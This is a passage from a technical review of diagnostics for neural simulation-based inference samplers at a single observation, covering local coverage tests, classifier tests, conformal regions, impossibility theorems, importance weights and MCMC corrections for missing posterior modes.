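For example, if the sampler puts 50% of its draws below some value of θ, but R(0.5 | y₀) = 0.75, the true posterior probability below that value is 75%. Dey, Zhao and colleagues (2022) built a method on this identity in *Conditionally Calibrated Predictive Distributions by Probability-Probability Map*. They first called the method Cal-PIT and later renamed it LADaR. They draw several random levels α for every simulated pair and train one network on the data and the level together, rather than fitting a separate regression at each level. The network's output can only rise with α, so the corrected distribution function is always valid.

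Dey and colleagues' method applies a different correction for each dataset. Recalibrating with pooled ranks, by contrast, can flatten the histogram while leaving each posterior wrong. In a test problem with two inputs, they compared their method's 90% prediction sets with those of three other methods. With at least 2,000 data points, only their method consistently reached 90% coverage across the input space.

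Xing and colleagues had already estimated the same function under the name "distortion map". They model the density of the scaled rank at y as a Beta distribution and train a small network to output its two parameters for each dataset. When both equal 1, the density is flat and the sampler passes. They use only simulations near the observed data, and they use the fitted curve to describe the error rather than to test for it formally. They argue that an approximate posterior is always somewhat wrong, so the user needs to know where and by how much.

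They tried it on a friendship network of 34 karate club members with 78 ties, using a three-parameter model for which a slow, very accurate algorithm could supply the true posterior. They simulated 300,000 networks and trained on the 15% most similar to the real one. For comparison, they also pooled the ranks of the nearest 2.5%, as in the earlier tests for approximate Bayesian computation (ABC). Pooling gave the wrong verdict at the observed data in both directions:

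| Approximation and parameter | Pooled neighbours | Distortion map at the real data | True state at the real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC with regression adjustment, third parameter | nearly flat, looks healthy | too wide | too wide |
| Adjusted pseudolikelihood, first parameter | uneven, looks faulty | close to flat | excellent |

To explain the false alarm, they computed the true coverage of the second method's 80% intervals on 200 simulated networks near the real one. Coverage was close to 80% at the real data and for many of the simulated networks, but much lower in one part of the neighbourhood. The pooled histogram averaged over the areas of good and poor coverage, while the regression could separate them because it let the error vary within the neighbourhood.

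### A classifier that compares whole posteriors

Rank-based methods examine one test quantity at a time, so they can miss a wrong correlation between parameters. *L-C2ST* (Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues, 2023) proposed a local test of the whole posterior. Its null hypothesis is that q(θ | y₀) = p(θ | y₀) for every θ, where q is the sampler's density. The test has four steps.

1. Simulate pairs (θ, y) and label them 1.
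2. For each y, take one draw from the sampler, pair it with the same y, and label this pair 0.
3. Train a classifier to estimate d(θ, y), the probability that a pair has label 1.
4. Take many draws θᵢ from the sampler at y₀ and average (d(θᵢ, y₀) − 1/2)².

The best possible classifier outputs d = p/(p + q), with both densities evaluated at θ given y. This equals g/(1 + g), where g is the density ratio that detects every wrong sampler when used in SBC. The statistic is zero only if d equals 1/2 wherever the sampler puts draws, in which case the two posteriors are identical. Step 4 doesn't need draws from the true posterior at y₀, which are unavailable. To set a threshold, the tester shuffles the labels and retrains the classifier many times.

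Many amortized samplers are normalizing flows, networks that transform standard normal noise into posterior draws and can run in reverse. Linhart and colleagues test these samplers by converting the true parameters back into noise and checking whether the result is standard normal at y₀. The classifiers that set the test's threshold then don't depend on the sampler, so a tester can train them once and reuse them for any network on the same problem.

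On benchmark problems with known posteriors, the test kept its false-alarm rate at 5%. For clearly wrong networks, trained on only 1,000 simulations, the test needed about 2,000 further simulations to reach full power on problems with two and five parameters, and about 5,000 on one with ten parameters and ten data values. With 10,000 simulations, one test statistic took under a minute to compute, compared with about 9 to 16 minutes for a local coverage test.

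Results for more accurate networks are less encouraging. Linhart and colleagues compared their statistic at 100 observations with an "oracle" version that used true posterior draws. On four of the six problems, neither form of the local test had a statistically significant correlation with the oracle for networks trained on 100,000 simulations. They explain that the statistics approach zero for accurate networks and become hard to tell from noise. A sampler with a targeted bias is by definition accurate almost everywhere, so finding its bad observations requires ranking observations under these same conditions.

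The local statistic was also usually smaller than the oracle's, which makes the test less sensitive. On one problem it was larger, possibly because the classifier had overfitted to observations where the network was inaccurate and so overestimated the error at observations where the network was accurate.

Their main application was a model of brain signals with four parameters and recordings of 1,024 time points. For a network trained on 50,000 simulations, SBC found no error when it checked each parameter separately, but a pooled coverage test on all four together did. They then ran the local test on nine simulated recordings that differed only in the gain parameter. The measured error was lowest when the gain was near zero and rose towards both edges of the prior. At a gain of 10, the test rejected the posterior, which was biased for three parameters and too wide. Here the local test showed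 where the error occurred and what form it took, although a pooled test could already detect it.

### Credible regions with local coverage

*CP4SBI* (Cabezas, Santos and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the sampler's credible regions instead of its whole distribution. A 90% credible region typically contains all parameter values whose estimated posterior density exceeds some threshold. If the sampler is overconfident, the region contains the true parameter less than 90% of the time. Conformal prediction, a general method for producing sets with guaranteed coverage, corrects this on average by using held-out simulations to set the threshold. It chooses one threshold for all datasets, which the estimated density at the true parameter exceeds in about 90% of those simulations.

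CP4SBI offers two ways to make the threshold depend on the data. LoCart grows a regression tree that splits the datasets into groups, called leaves, with similar densities at the true parameter, and sets a threshold in each leaf. The regions then have at least 90% coverage within every leaf, for any number of simulations. The proof requires separate simulations for growing the tree and setting the thresholds. The experiments used the same ones for both, and the paper reports that this made little practical difference. The CDF version converts each density to its percentile among the densities of the sampler's draws for that dataset, then uses one threshold for the percentiles.

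Cabezas and colleagues measured the conditional-coverage error, the absolute difference between 90% and a region's true coverage at an observation, averaged over observations. With 8,000 simulations for training and 2,000 for calibration, LoCart and the CDF version both performed better than existing methods on eight of ten benchmark problems. A single global threshold did better on a predator–prey model. With only 2,000 simulations in total, LoCart was no better than the global threshold because its leaves contained too little data. The CDF version was still among the best on nine problems.

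LoCart enlarged the network's regions on some problems and shrank them on others. The network's own regions were about 18% smaller than LoCart's on one two-parameter problem and about 35% larger on another. For most problems, the error is an average over just ten observations, so an average of 2 percentage points could mean 2 points at every observation, or 20 points at one and none at the other nine.

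The CDF version's guarantee at individual observations applies only in the limit, and it requires the sampler to converge to the true posterior at almost every dataset. For a finite sampler, the proof bounds the percentile's error at y₀ by √(KL/2), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the sampler's output and the true posterior there. This bound is small where the sampler is already accurate, but when the divergence is 2 or more, it is at least 1 and doesn't restrict the error.

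### Smoothness and neighbours

All these methods assume that there are enough datasets near y₀ and that the sampler's error varies smoothly enough for those datasets to indicate the error at y₀. Zhao and colleagues write only that local coverage "often varies smoothly" with the data. The other papers state the assumption as a condition on the estimator, requiring that the classifier be optimal, that the network be able to represent the true distortion map, or that the regression converge at every dataset.

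This is a substantial assumption for trained networks, since targeted changes too small to see can drastically alter their posteriors. Even a smooth function can vary a lot between distant points, and neighbours in high-dimensional data are usually far apart. Dey and colleagues prove that the average squared error of the corrected distribution shrinks like n^(−κ), where n is the number of simulations and κ depends on the smoothness of R and the dimension of the data. For a function with two bounded derivatives on d-dimensional data, the best possible κ is 4/(4 + d), a standard result in regression theory.

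| Dimension of the data | κ | Extra simulations for a tenfold smaller squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 18 times as many |
| 10 | 0.29 | 3,200 times as many |
| 100 | 0.04 | 10²⁶ times as many |

Performance in practice can be much better if the error depends on only a few features and the regression finds them, as it did with the 400-pixel galaxy images. This improvement doesn't occur when the error depends on a fine detail of the data.

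### A bias between 4.00 and 4.01

Even in one dimension, these tests can miss an error that affects only a narrow range of observations. Suppose a sampler for the Gaussian model is exact except when the measurement is between 4.00 and 4.01, where its draws are too high by 1.5, about two posterior standard deviations. At y₀ = 4.005, the true posterior is roughly N(2, 1/2), but the sampler draws from roughly N(3.5, 1/2). About 98% of the true posterior lies below the sampler's median, so R(0.5 | y₀) is about 0.98 instead of 0.5.

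The prior predictive density of N(0, 2) at 4.005 is 0.0051. The interval is 0.01 wide, so it has probability 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ and contains about one dataset in 19,500. With 10,000 simulations, there is a 60% chance that none falls in it. The table shows what each method would then report at y₀, apart from chance variation.

| Method | Report at y₀ = 4.005 |
|---|---|
| Local coverage test | R̂(α) close to α; no rejection |
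| LADaR | almost no correction; posterior stays near N(3.5, 1/2) |
| Distortion map | flat density |
| L-C2ST | classifier probabilities close to 1/2; no rejection |
| CP4SBI | "90%" region that contains the true parameter about 32% of the time |

In the published CP4SBI experiments, each leaf had to contain at least 300 of the 2,000 calibration pairs. With that minimum in this example, the leaf containing 4.005 would have to extend down to about 1.5. The faulty interval would make up only 0.03% of that leaf, so the leaf's guarantee would hold even if every region in the interval missed the true parameter.

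More simulations help only if the regression has fine enough resolution near y₀. The next table is for a million simulations and a simple average over a window centred on y₀.

| Width of window | Datasets in window | Share from faulty interval | Expected R̂(0.5) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,900 | 0.9% | 0.504 | 0.007 |
| 0.2 | 1,030 | 5% | 0.524 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 510 | 10% | 0.548 | 0.022 |
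| 0.01 | 51 | 100% | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The narrowest window makes the fault obvious, but a tester who doesn't know about the interval has no reason to choose it. Zhao and colleagues advise picking the regression with the lowest prediction error on held-out data. At α = 0.5, a regression that fits the faulty interval perfectly lowers the average squared error from 0.25 by only about 0.00001, so this rule would usually select a wide window that smooths out the fault.

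### What no test can guarantee at a single point

Statisticians have proved that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates a theorem by Vovk (2012) and by Lei and Wasserman (2014) about methods that predict an interval for an outcome, such as a patient's response to a drug, from features such as age and symptoms. If a method guarantees 90% coverage at almost every value of the features, whatever the distribution of the data, then its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every value that has probability zero on its own.

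The proof starts with any distribution and changes it only in a tiny region around a chosen point, where the outcomes are moved to an arbitrary value v. A finite sample will almost certainly contain nothing from that region, so the method can't distinguish the two distributions. To be valid for both, its interval at the chosen point must include v about 90% of the time. Since v could be anything, the interval must have infinite average length. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating a conditional mean or median.

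Barber and colleagues also consider a weaker goal, 1 − α coverage in every group with probability at least δ. A method can achieve this by targeting average coverage of 1 − αδ, because even if all its errors fall in one such group, coverage there is still at least 1 − α. They prove that no method valid for all distributions can do substantially better. Guaranteeing 90% coverage in a group as rare as the faulty interval would require average coverage of 99.9995%. In the Gaussian model, this makes the intervals 2.8 times as wide, and standard conformal prediction would return the whole real line unless it had about 195,000 calibration pairs. Useful guarantees are possible if the groups are restricted to a simple family, such as all patients within some distance of a given patient.

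The same argument applies to tests of samplers. Suppose two simulators differ only on datasets in a tiny interval around y₀, and a sampler is exact for one of them. A test that uses the simulators only by running them cannot distinguish them unless a simulation falls in the interval, so the earlier limit on the power of pooled tests also applies to local tests. As the interval shrinks, that limit falls to the false-alarm rate, so no finite number of simulations can give a test power at a single point against every possible error.

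About 59,000 simulations give a 95% chance that at least one simulated observation falls between 4.00 and 4.01. A known interval can be covered by running enough simulations, but there is always a narrower interval that the same number would miss.

### Running the sampler at the observation itself

The tester also has information that the impossibility results leave out. Anyone with access to the sampler can run it at y₀ as often as they like, and the simulator's code may show that the true posterior changes smoothly with the data. In the Gaussian model, the true posterior mean moves by only 0.005 between measurements of 4.00 and 4.01. A tester who runs the faulty sampler at 3.99 and 4.005 sees its mean jump from 2.0 to 3.5, far more than the true posterior mean could change over that interval.

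The local coverage test makes no use of this, because it ranks each neighbour's true parameter among the sampler's draws for that neighbour and never runs the sampler at y₀. The tester can instead rank the neighbours' true parameters among the draws for y₀. With 10,000 simulations, about ten measurements fall within 0.1 of 4.005. Their true posteriors are centred within 0.05 of the true posterior at y₀, so the ranks are nearly uniform for a correct sampler. For the faulty sampler, about 98% of the true parameters fall below the median of its draws. With ten neighbours, at least nine true parameters fall on the same side of the median about 99% of the time, compared with 2% for a correct sampler. The local average with a window of the same width would need about 1.6 million simulations for a 50% chance of detecting the fault.

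This version requires only the true posterior to be smooth and assumes nothing about the sampler. The neighbours need to resemble y₀ only in the features that affect the true posterior. For example, if each dataset contains ten measurements and the true posterior depends only on their average, a similar average is enough, even if the sampler fails in response to one particular pattern of noise.

The tester has to know which features matter. In the Gaussian model a formula identifies them, but most simulators have no short list of sufficient features. If the tester matches on too few, the neighbours' parameters come from a wider distribution than the posterior at y₀, and a correct sampler can fail the test. Matching on too many leaves no neighbours. This is the problem of choosing summaries and a tolerance in ABC, and the comparison is at best as accurate as the ABC posterior that the neighbours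 represent.

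## Importance weights and MCMC corrections at a single observation

An analyst who can compute the joint density p(θ, y) = p(θ) p(y | θ) can check a sampler at a single observation without simulating neighbouring observations. At a fixed y, the joint density is proportional to the true posterior, so the analyst can compare it with the network's density q(θ | y) at each draw. The same comparison can also correct the draws, with the network serving as a learned proposal. However, it covers only the parameter values that the network proposes.

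Many simulators have no computable likelihood, so this approach cannot be used with them. Picchini uses a classifier to estimate the missing ratio, but any classifier error carries over into the correction.

### Importance weights and their diagnostics

For draws θ₁, …, θₙ from q(θ | y), the importance weights are

wᵢ = p(θᵢ, y) / q(θᵢ | y).

Draws get large weights where the network proposes too rarely and small weights where it proposes too often. The weighted average Σ wᵢ h(θᵢ) / Σ wᵢ estimates the posterior mean of any quantity h. The unknown evidence p(y) multiplies every weight equally, so it cancels from the average. If the network is exact, every weight equals p(y).

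The effective sample size measures how uneven the weights are:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size of n weighted draws equals n when all the weights are equal and is close to 1 when one weight dominates. Dividing it by n gives the efficiency.

The sampler that fails only for measurements between 4.00 and 4.01 gives draws at 4.005 that are 2.12 posterior standard deviations too high. A shift of d posterior standard deviations reduces the importance-sampling efficiency to exp(−d²), which is 1.1% here, so 10,000 draws have an effective sample size of about 110. The low efficiency reveals the fault without any simulations, and the importance-weighted mean is close to the correct value of 2.

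The effective sample size is less reliable when the proposal is too narrow. The largest weights then belong to parameter values far in the tails, and the draws may not include any of them. The Pareto-k diagnostic checks for this problem by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights. The shape parameter k is larger when the weights have a heavier tail, and the weights have infinite variance if k is above 1/2. According to *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015), estimates are usable up to a k of about 0.7, but above that they converge impractically slowly. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, proposed using k to judge approximate posteriors. With 10,000 draws, their method fits the distribution to the 300 largest weights.

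In the Gaussian model, both diagnostics have exact values in the limit of unlimited draws:

| Network's output | Efficiency | k |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 0 |
| Too high by one standard deviation | 37% | 0 |
| Twice the correct standard deviation | 66% | below 0 |
| 80% of the correct standard deviation | 83% | 0.36 |
| Half the correct standard deviation | 0% | 0.75 |

In a model with many parameters, errors that hardly matter for any single parameter can add up to a low overall efficiency. For example, if 20 independent parameters each have 80% of the correct standard deviation, the overall efficiency is about 2%. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) likewise notes that k tends to rise with the number of parameters and that a large k does not necessarily make an approximation useless.

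The workflow of Li and colleagues uses k to decide which datasets need MCMC. Of the 3,773 datasets that failed its distance test, 2,824 had a k of 0.7 or less, so the workflow accepted their weighted draws. By default, the workflow computes weights only for datasets that fail the distance test, but Li and colleagues suggest computing them for every dataset when accuracy matters most. In their largest application, computing weights for 1,502 datasets took 47 minutes, so all 15,000 would take about eight hours. They estimate that MCMC on all 15,000 would take eight days.

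### Gravitational-wave signals

Physicists use importance weights to correct neural estimates of the properties of merging black holes. In *Rapid Multiparameter Gravitational-Wave Tests of General Relativity with Neural Posterior Estimation*, Su, Yang and Wang (2026) analysed two real signals with 21 parameters, six of which measure departures from general relativity. They trained a separate network for each signal on three million simulations. They also analysed both signals with nested sampling, a conventional method that doesn't use the networks.

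| | GW150914 | GW250114 |
|---|---|---|
| Draws from the network | 350,000 | 2.5 million |
| Effective sample size | 4,231 | 1,037 |
| Efficiency | 1.21% | 0.041% |
| Elapsed time, network and weights | 38 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| Elapsed time, nested sampling | 177 hours | 238 hours |
| Processor hours, weights | 74 | 521 |
| Processor hours, nested sampling | 499 | 1,485 |

The two methods agreed closely on both signals. Processor hours fell only about sevenfold for GW150914 and threefold for GW250114, much less than elapsed time did, and each network also took about 67 hours to train. GW250114 is roughly three times as strong relative to the noise, which makes its posterior narrower and harder to match. Even so, an efficiency of 0.041% over 21 parameters corresponds to about 69% per parameter if the errors are equal and independent.

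*Accurate and efficient simulation-based inference for massive black-hole binaries with LISA* (2026) shows how importance weights distinguish good proposals from bad ones. In three simulated cases with 20,000 draws each, the efficiency was 50%, 12% and 0.05%. The network's uncorrected posterior closely matched nested sampling in the first case and deviated slightly in the second. In the third, the network often proposed values with low posterior density, and the effective sample size was 10.

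### A missing mode leaves the weights perfect

Suppose the posterior at y has two well-separated modes, A with 70% of the probability and B with 30%. The network never proposes values in B, but within A its density is exactly proportional to the posterior. That density is p(θ | y)/0.7, so every importance weight equals 0.7 p(y).

Since the weights are constant, the effective sample size is n and k is 0, as for an exact sampler. But if A is centred on 0 and B on 10, the posterior mean is 3 and the weighted estimate is 0. The average weight is 30% below the evidence p(y), but the analyst doesn't know p(y) and so can't notice the difference.

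Yao and colleagues give a similar example in which k is 0. *Gradients should stay on Path* (2022) makes the same point about the effective sample size, which is insensitive to missing modes when computed from the model's own draws. A version that uses draws from the true distribution is sensitive to missing modes, but such draws may be very hard to obtain.

With enough draws, weighted estimates converge to the right answer if the proposal gives some probability to every region where the posterior does. The usual normalizing flows meet this condition because their density is positive everywhere, but it can be so small in a region that draws rarely land there. If the network proposes B with probability 10⁻⁶, then 10,000 draws miss it 99% of the time, and even 350,000 draws, as many as for GW150914, miss it 70% of the time. When one of 10,000 draws does land in B, its weight is about 430,000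 times that of a draw in A. The estimated share of B jumps from 0% to 98%, which is still wrong, but the effective sample size falls from 10,000 to about 1, which makes the problem detectable.

Trained networks do lose modes. Nicoli, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating Mode-Collapse for Flow-based Sampling of Lattice Field Theories*, studied a physical model with two mirror-image modes. They trained flows on the flows' own draws, which barely penalizes a missing mode. One flow missed one of the modes, and with it half of the distribution.

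Amortized training uses draws from the true joint distribution, so it penalizes omissions much more. In the example with modes A and B, the omission adds about 3.5 to the loss at that dataset. Li and colleagues expect undertrained amortized networks to produce posteriors that are too wide, which weights can usually correct when there are few parameters. But an omission on very few datasets adds almost nothing to the average loss.

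### The same failure in a Markov chain

An independence Metropolis–Hastings chain uses the weights to accept or reject proposals. At each step, it draws θ′ from q regardless of its current position θ, and moves there with probability min(1, w(θ′)/w(θ)). Otherwise, it stays at θ. In the long run, its draws follow the exact posterior if q covers it.

If q omits B completely, all the weights are equal and the chain accepts every proposal, so its output looks like a perfect set of independent draws. If q proposes B with probability 10⁻⁶, a chain that starts in A misses B in 99% of runs of 10,000 steps. Once the chain enters B, it stays for about 430,000 steps on average, because it rejects nearly every proposal to return to A. In the long run it spends 30% of its time in B, but an analyst would need many millions of steps to see this.

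A theorem by Mengersen and Tweedie gives the speed of convergence. Let M be the largest ratio of posterior density to proposal density. After n steps, the chain's probability for any event differs from the true posterior probability by at most

(1 − 1/M)ⁿ.

Wang (2020), in *Exact Convergence Analysis of the Independent Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms*, proved that for continuous distributions this bound is the exact error from the worst starting point. In the example, M is 0.3/10⁻⁶ = 300,000, so the bound is still 0.97 after 10,000 steps and takes about 1.4 million steps to fall to 0.01. A chain that starts with a draw from A has a smaller error, but that error only falls from 0.30 to 0.29 in the first 10,000 steps.

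The analyst can't learn M from such a run, because the draws in A all have the same weight, which suggests that M is 1 and that the chain converges immediately. If the proposal is a normal distribution narrower than a normal posterior, the ratio has no upper bound and the theorem rules out any geometric rate of convergence.

Leaving out the accept/reject step avoids computing the likelihood, but errors can then accumulate. Stevenson and colleagues use neural updates without this step. They prove that if a chain starts from the exact posterior, its error in any probability after t rounds of updates is at most √(tD/2), where D is the total Kullback–Leibler error of the neural updates in one round, averaged over the true posterior. If D is 0.0001, the bound is 0.07 after 100 rounds and 0.71 after 10,000.

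### Why simulated data can reveal the missing mode

With simulated data, unlike real data, the analyst also has the parameter θ̃ that generated the dataset, which is an exact draw from the posterior. If the posterior has modes A and B, with 30% of its mass in B, θ̃ lands in B 30% of the time, regardless of what the network proposes. When it does, its weight is 430,000 times that of the network's draws. If ten simulated datasets have the same problem, there is a 97% chance that θ̃ reveals it in at least one of them.

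Bidirectional Monte Carlo uses the exact draw to measure a sampler's error. *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ancha and Roy, 2016) applies it to annealed importance sampling, which moves draws from the prior to the posterior through a series of intermediate distributions.

1. Run the algorithm forwards, from the prior to the posterior. This gives an estimate of log p(y) that is too low on average.
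2. Run it backwards, starting from θ̃. This gives an estimate that is too high on average.
3. Subtract the first estimate from the second. On average, the gap is at least as large as the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions between the sampler's output and the posterior.

The same idea, applied to simple importance weights, shows what the exact draw adds. The forward estimate is nearly always log p(y) − 0.36, because the network's draws come from A. If θ̃ is also in A, the backward estimate is the same, so the gap is zero. If θ̃ is in B, the backward estimate is log p(y) + 12.6, so the gap is about 13. The average gap is 3.9, the sum of the two divergences.

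Grosse and colleagues tested the bound on small grids where they could compute the true divergence. On a grid with four modes separated by a barrier, the true value was about 1.09 and the bound was 1.18. On an easier problem, the bound was more than ten times the true value, though both were small.

For real data, they estimate the model's hyperparameters, such as the noise variance, from the observations. They then simulate similar data, measure the sampler's error on it, and check that the forward runs behave similarly on both datasets. They describe this step as heuristic. If the sampler misses a mode of the real posterior, the estimated hyperparameters may be typical of the mode it found, and data simulated from them may not reproduce the problem. Localized SBC has a similar weakness, since it also draws parameters from around an approximate posterior.

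### Mixing the proposal with the prior

One remedy is a defensive mixture, which draws from the network most of the time and from the prior otherwise:

q_mix(θ | y) = (1 − ε) q(θ | y) + ε p(θ).

Picchini generates training simulations from such a mixture in case an early approximation collapses onto one mode. The mixture also limits the weights in importance sampling, because the ratio of the posterior to q_mix can't exceed the maximum likelihood divided by ε p(y). For a measurement of 1.4 in the Gaussian model with ε = 10%, M is at most 23, however bad the network is. A Metropolis–Hastings chain then reduces the error to about 0.01 in 100 steps.

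When the network is good and the prior is wide, the mixture wastes only about 10% of the draws. The main cost comes with many parameters, because draws from the prior rarely land in a small mode. Suppose that B covers a tenth of the prior range for each parameter. With ε = 10%, the number of draws needed for an average of one in B is:

| Parameters | Draws |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 3 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 10¹¹ |
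| 21 | 10²² |

Each draw also requires a likelihood evaluation, so the remedy is practical only for models with few parameters or broad modes. *Fortifying gravitational-wave population inference with normalizing flows* (2026) describes a related approach that raises the proposal's density where it is low. This reduces the risk of extreme weights but makes sampling less efficient in the main part of the distribution.

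### Starting chains elsewhere

Another remedy is to run ordinary MCMC, which moves in local steps, from starting points that don't come from the network. If some chains settle in A and others in B, comparing the chains reveals both modes. The standard convergence check makes this comparison, but as Grosse and colleagues point out, it can miss a mode if all the chains start near the same one.

Li and colleagues' workflow has this weakness because it starts its MCMC chains from the network's draws. Doing so shortened the warm-up in two of their four applications. In the other two, random starting points worked about equally well or better at first, so independent starting points do not always require much more computation.

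The analyst needs more chains when fewer starting points lead to B. If a tenth of the random starting points lead there, 30 chains will all miss it 4% of the time. If only one in 100 does, they will all miss it 74% of the time. The number of chains in each mode doesn't show how much posterior probability the mode holds, since a broad but improbable mode can attract most of them. But once the analyst knows where B is, they can add a distribution centred there to the proposal and use the importance weights to estimate B's share of the posterior probability.

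### Comparing with an independent sampler

The most direct check is to run another method in full on the observations that matter most, as Su and colleagues did with nested sampling. If the reference run is accurate, 30% of its draws are in B, so ten independent draws have a 97% chance of including at least one there. For a mode that holds only 1% of the posterior, about 300 independent draws give a 95% chance of including at least one.

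Nicoli and colleagues use reference draws to estimate how much of the distribution a flow covers. They multiply the average weight over the flow's draws by the average inverse weight over the reference draws. The product is close to 1 if the flow covers everything, and it would be 0.7 in the example with modes A and B. It was about 0.5 for the flow that dropped one of two equal modes.

An independent run is slow, and the network was trained for speed, so analysts can check only a few observations this way. The run can also miss the same mode as the network, particularly if the mode is narrow. Both methods usually rely on the same model, so their agreement is not evidence that the likelihood is correct. Su and colleagues, for example, used the same waveform model in both analyses.

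### Calibration of the corrected sampler

Analysts can run SBC on the weighted draws, but this again tests an average over datasets. If the network omits B on 0.1% of datasets and the correction is perfect on the rest, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would need about 20 million datasets for its threshold to fall to the size of the gap.

The correction also adds computing time for each dataset. In a separate study of 1,000 simulated signals, Su and colleagues took a median of 10.5 minutes per signal to compute the weights on 64 processor cores. At that rate, 3,000 signals processed one after another would take about three weeks.

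Their calibration check used 500 simulated signals for each network, with 50,000 draws per signal, and the ranks were broadly uniform. But they included only signals with an effective sample size above 100. At the efficiency they report for GW250114, 50,000 draws would give an effective sample size of about 21, so the check would have excluded a simulated signal like it.
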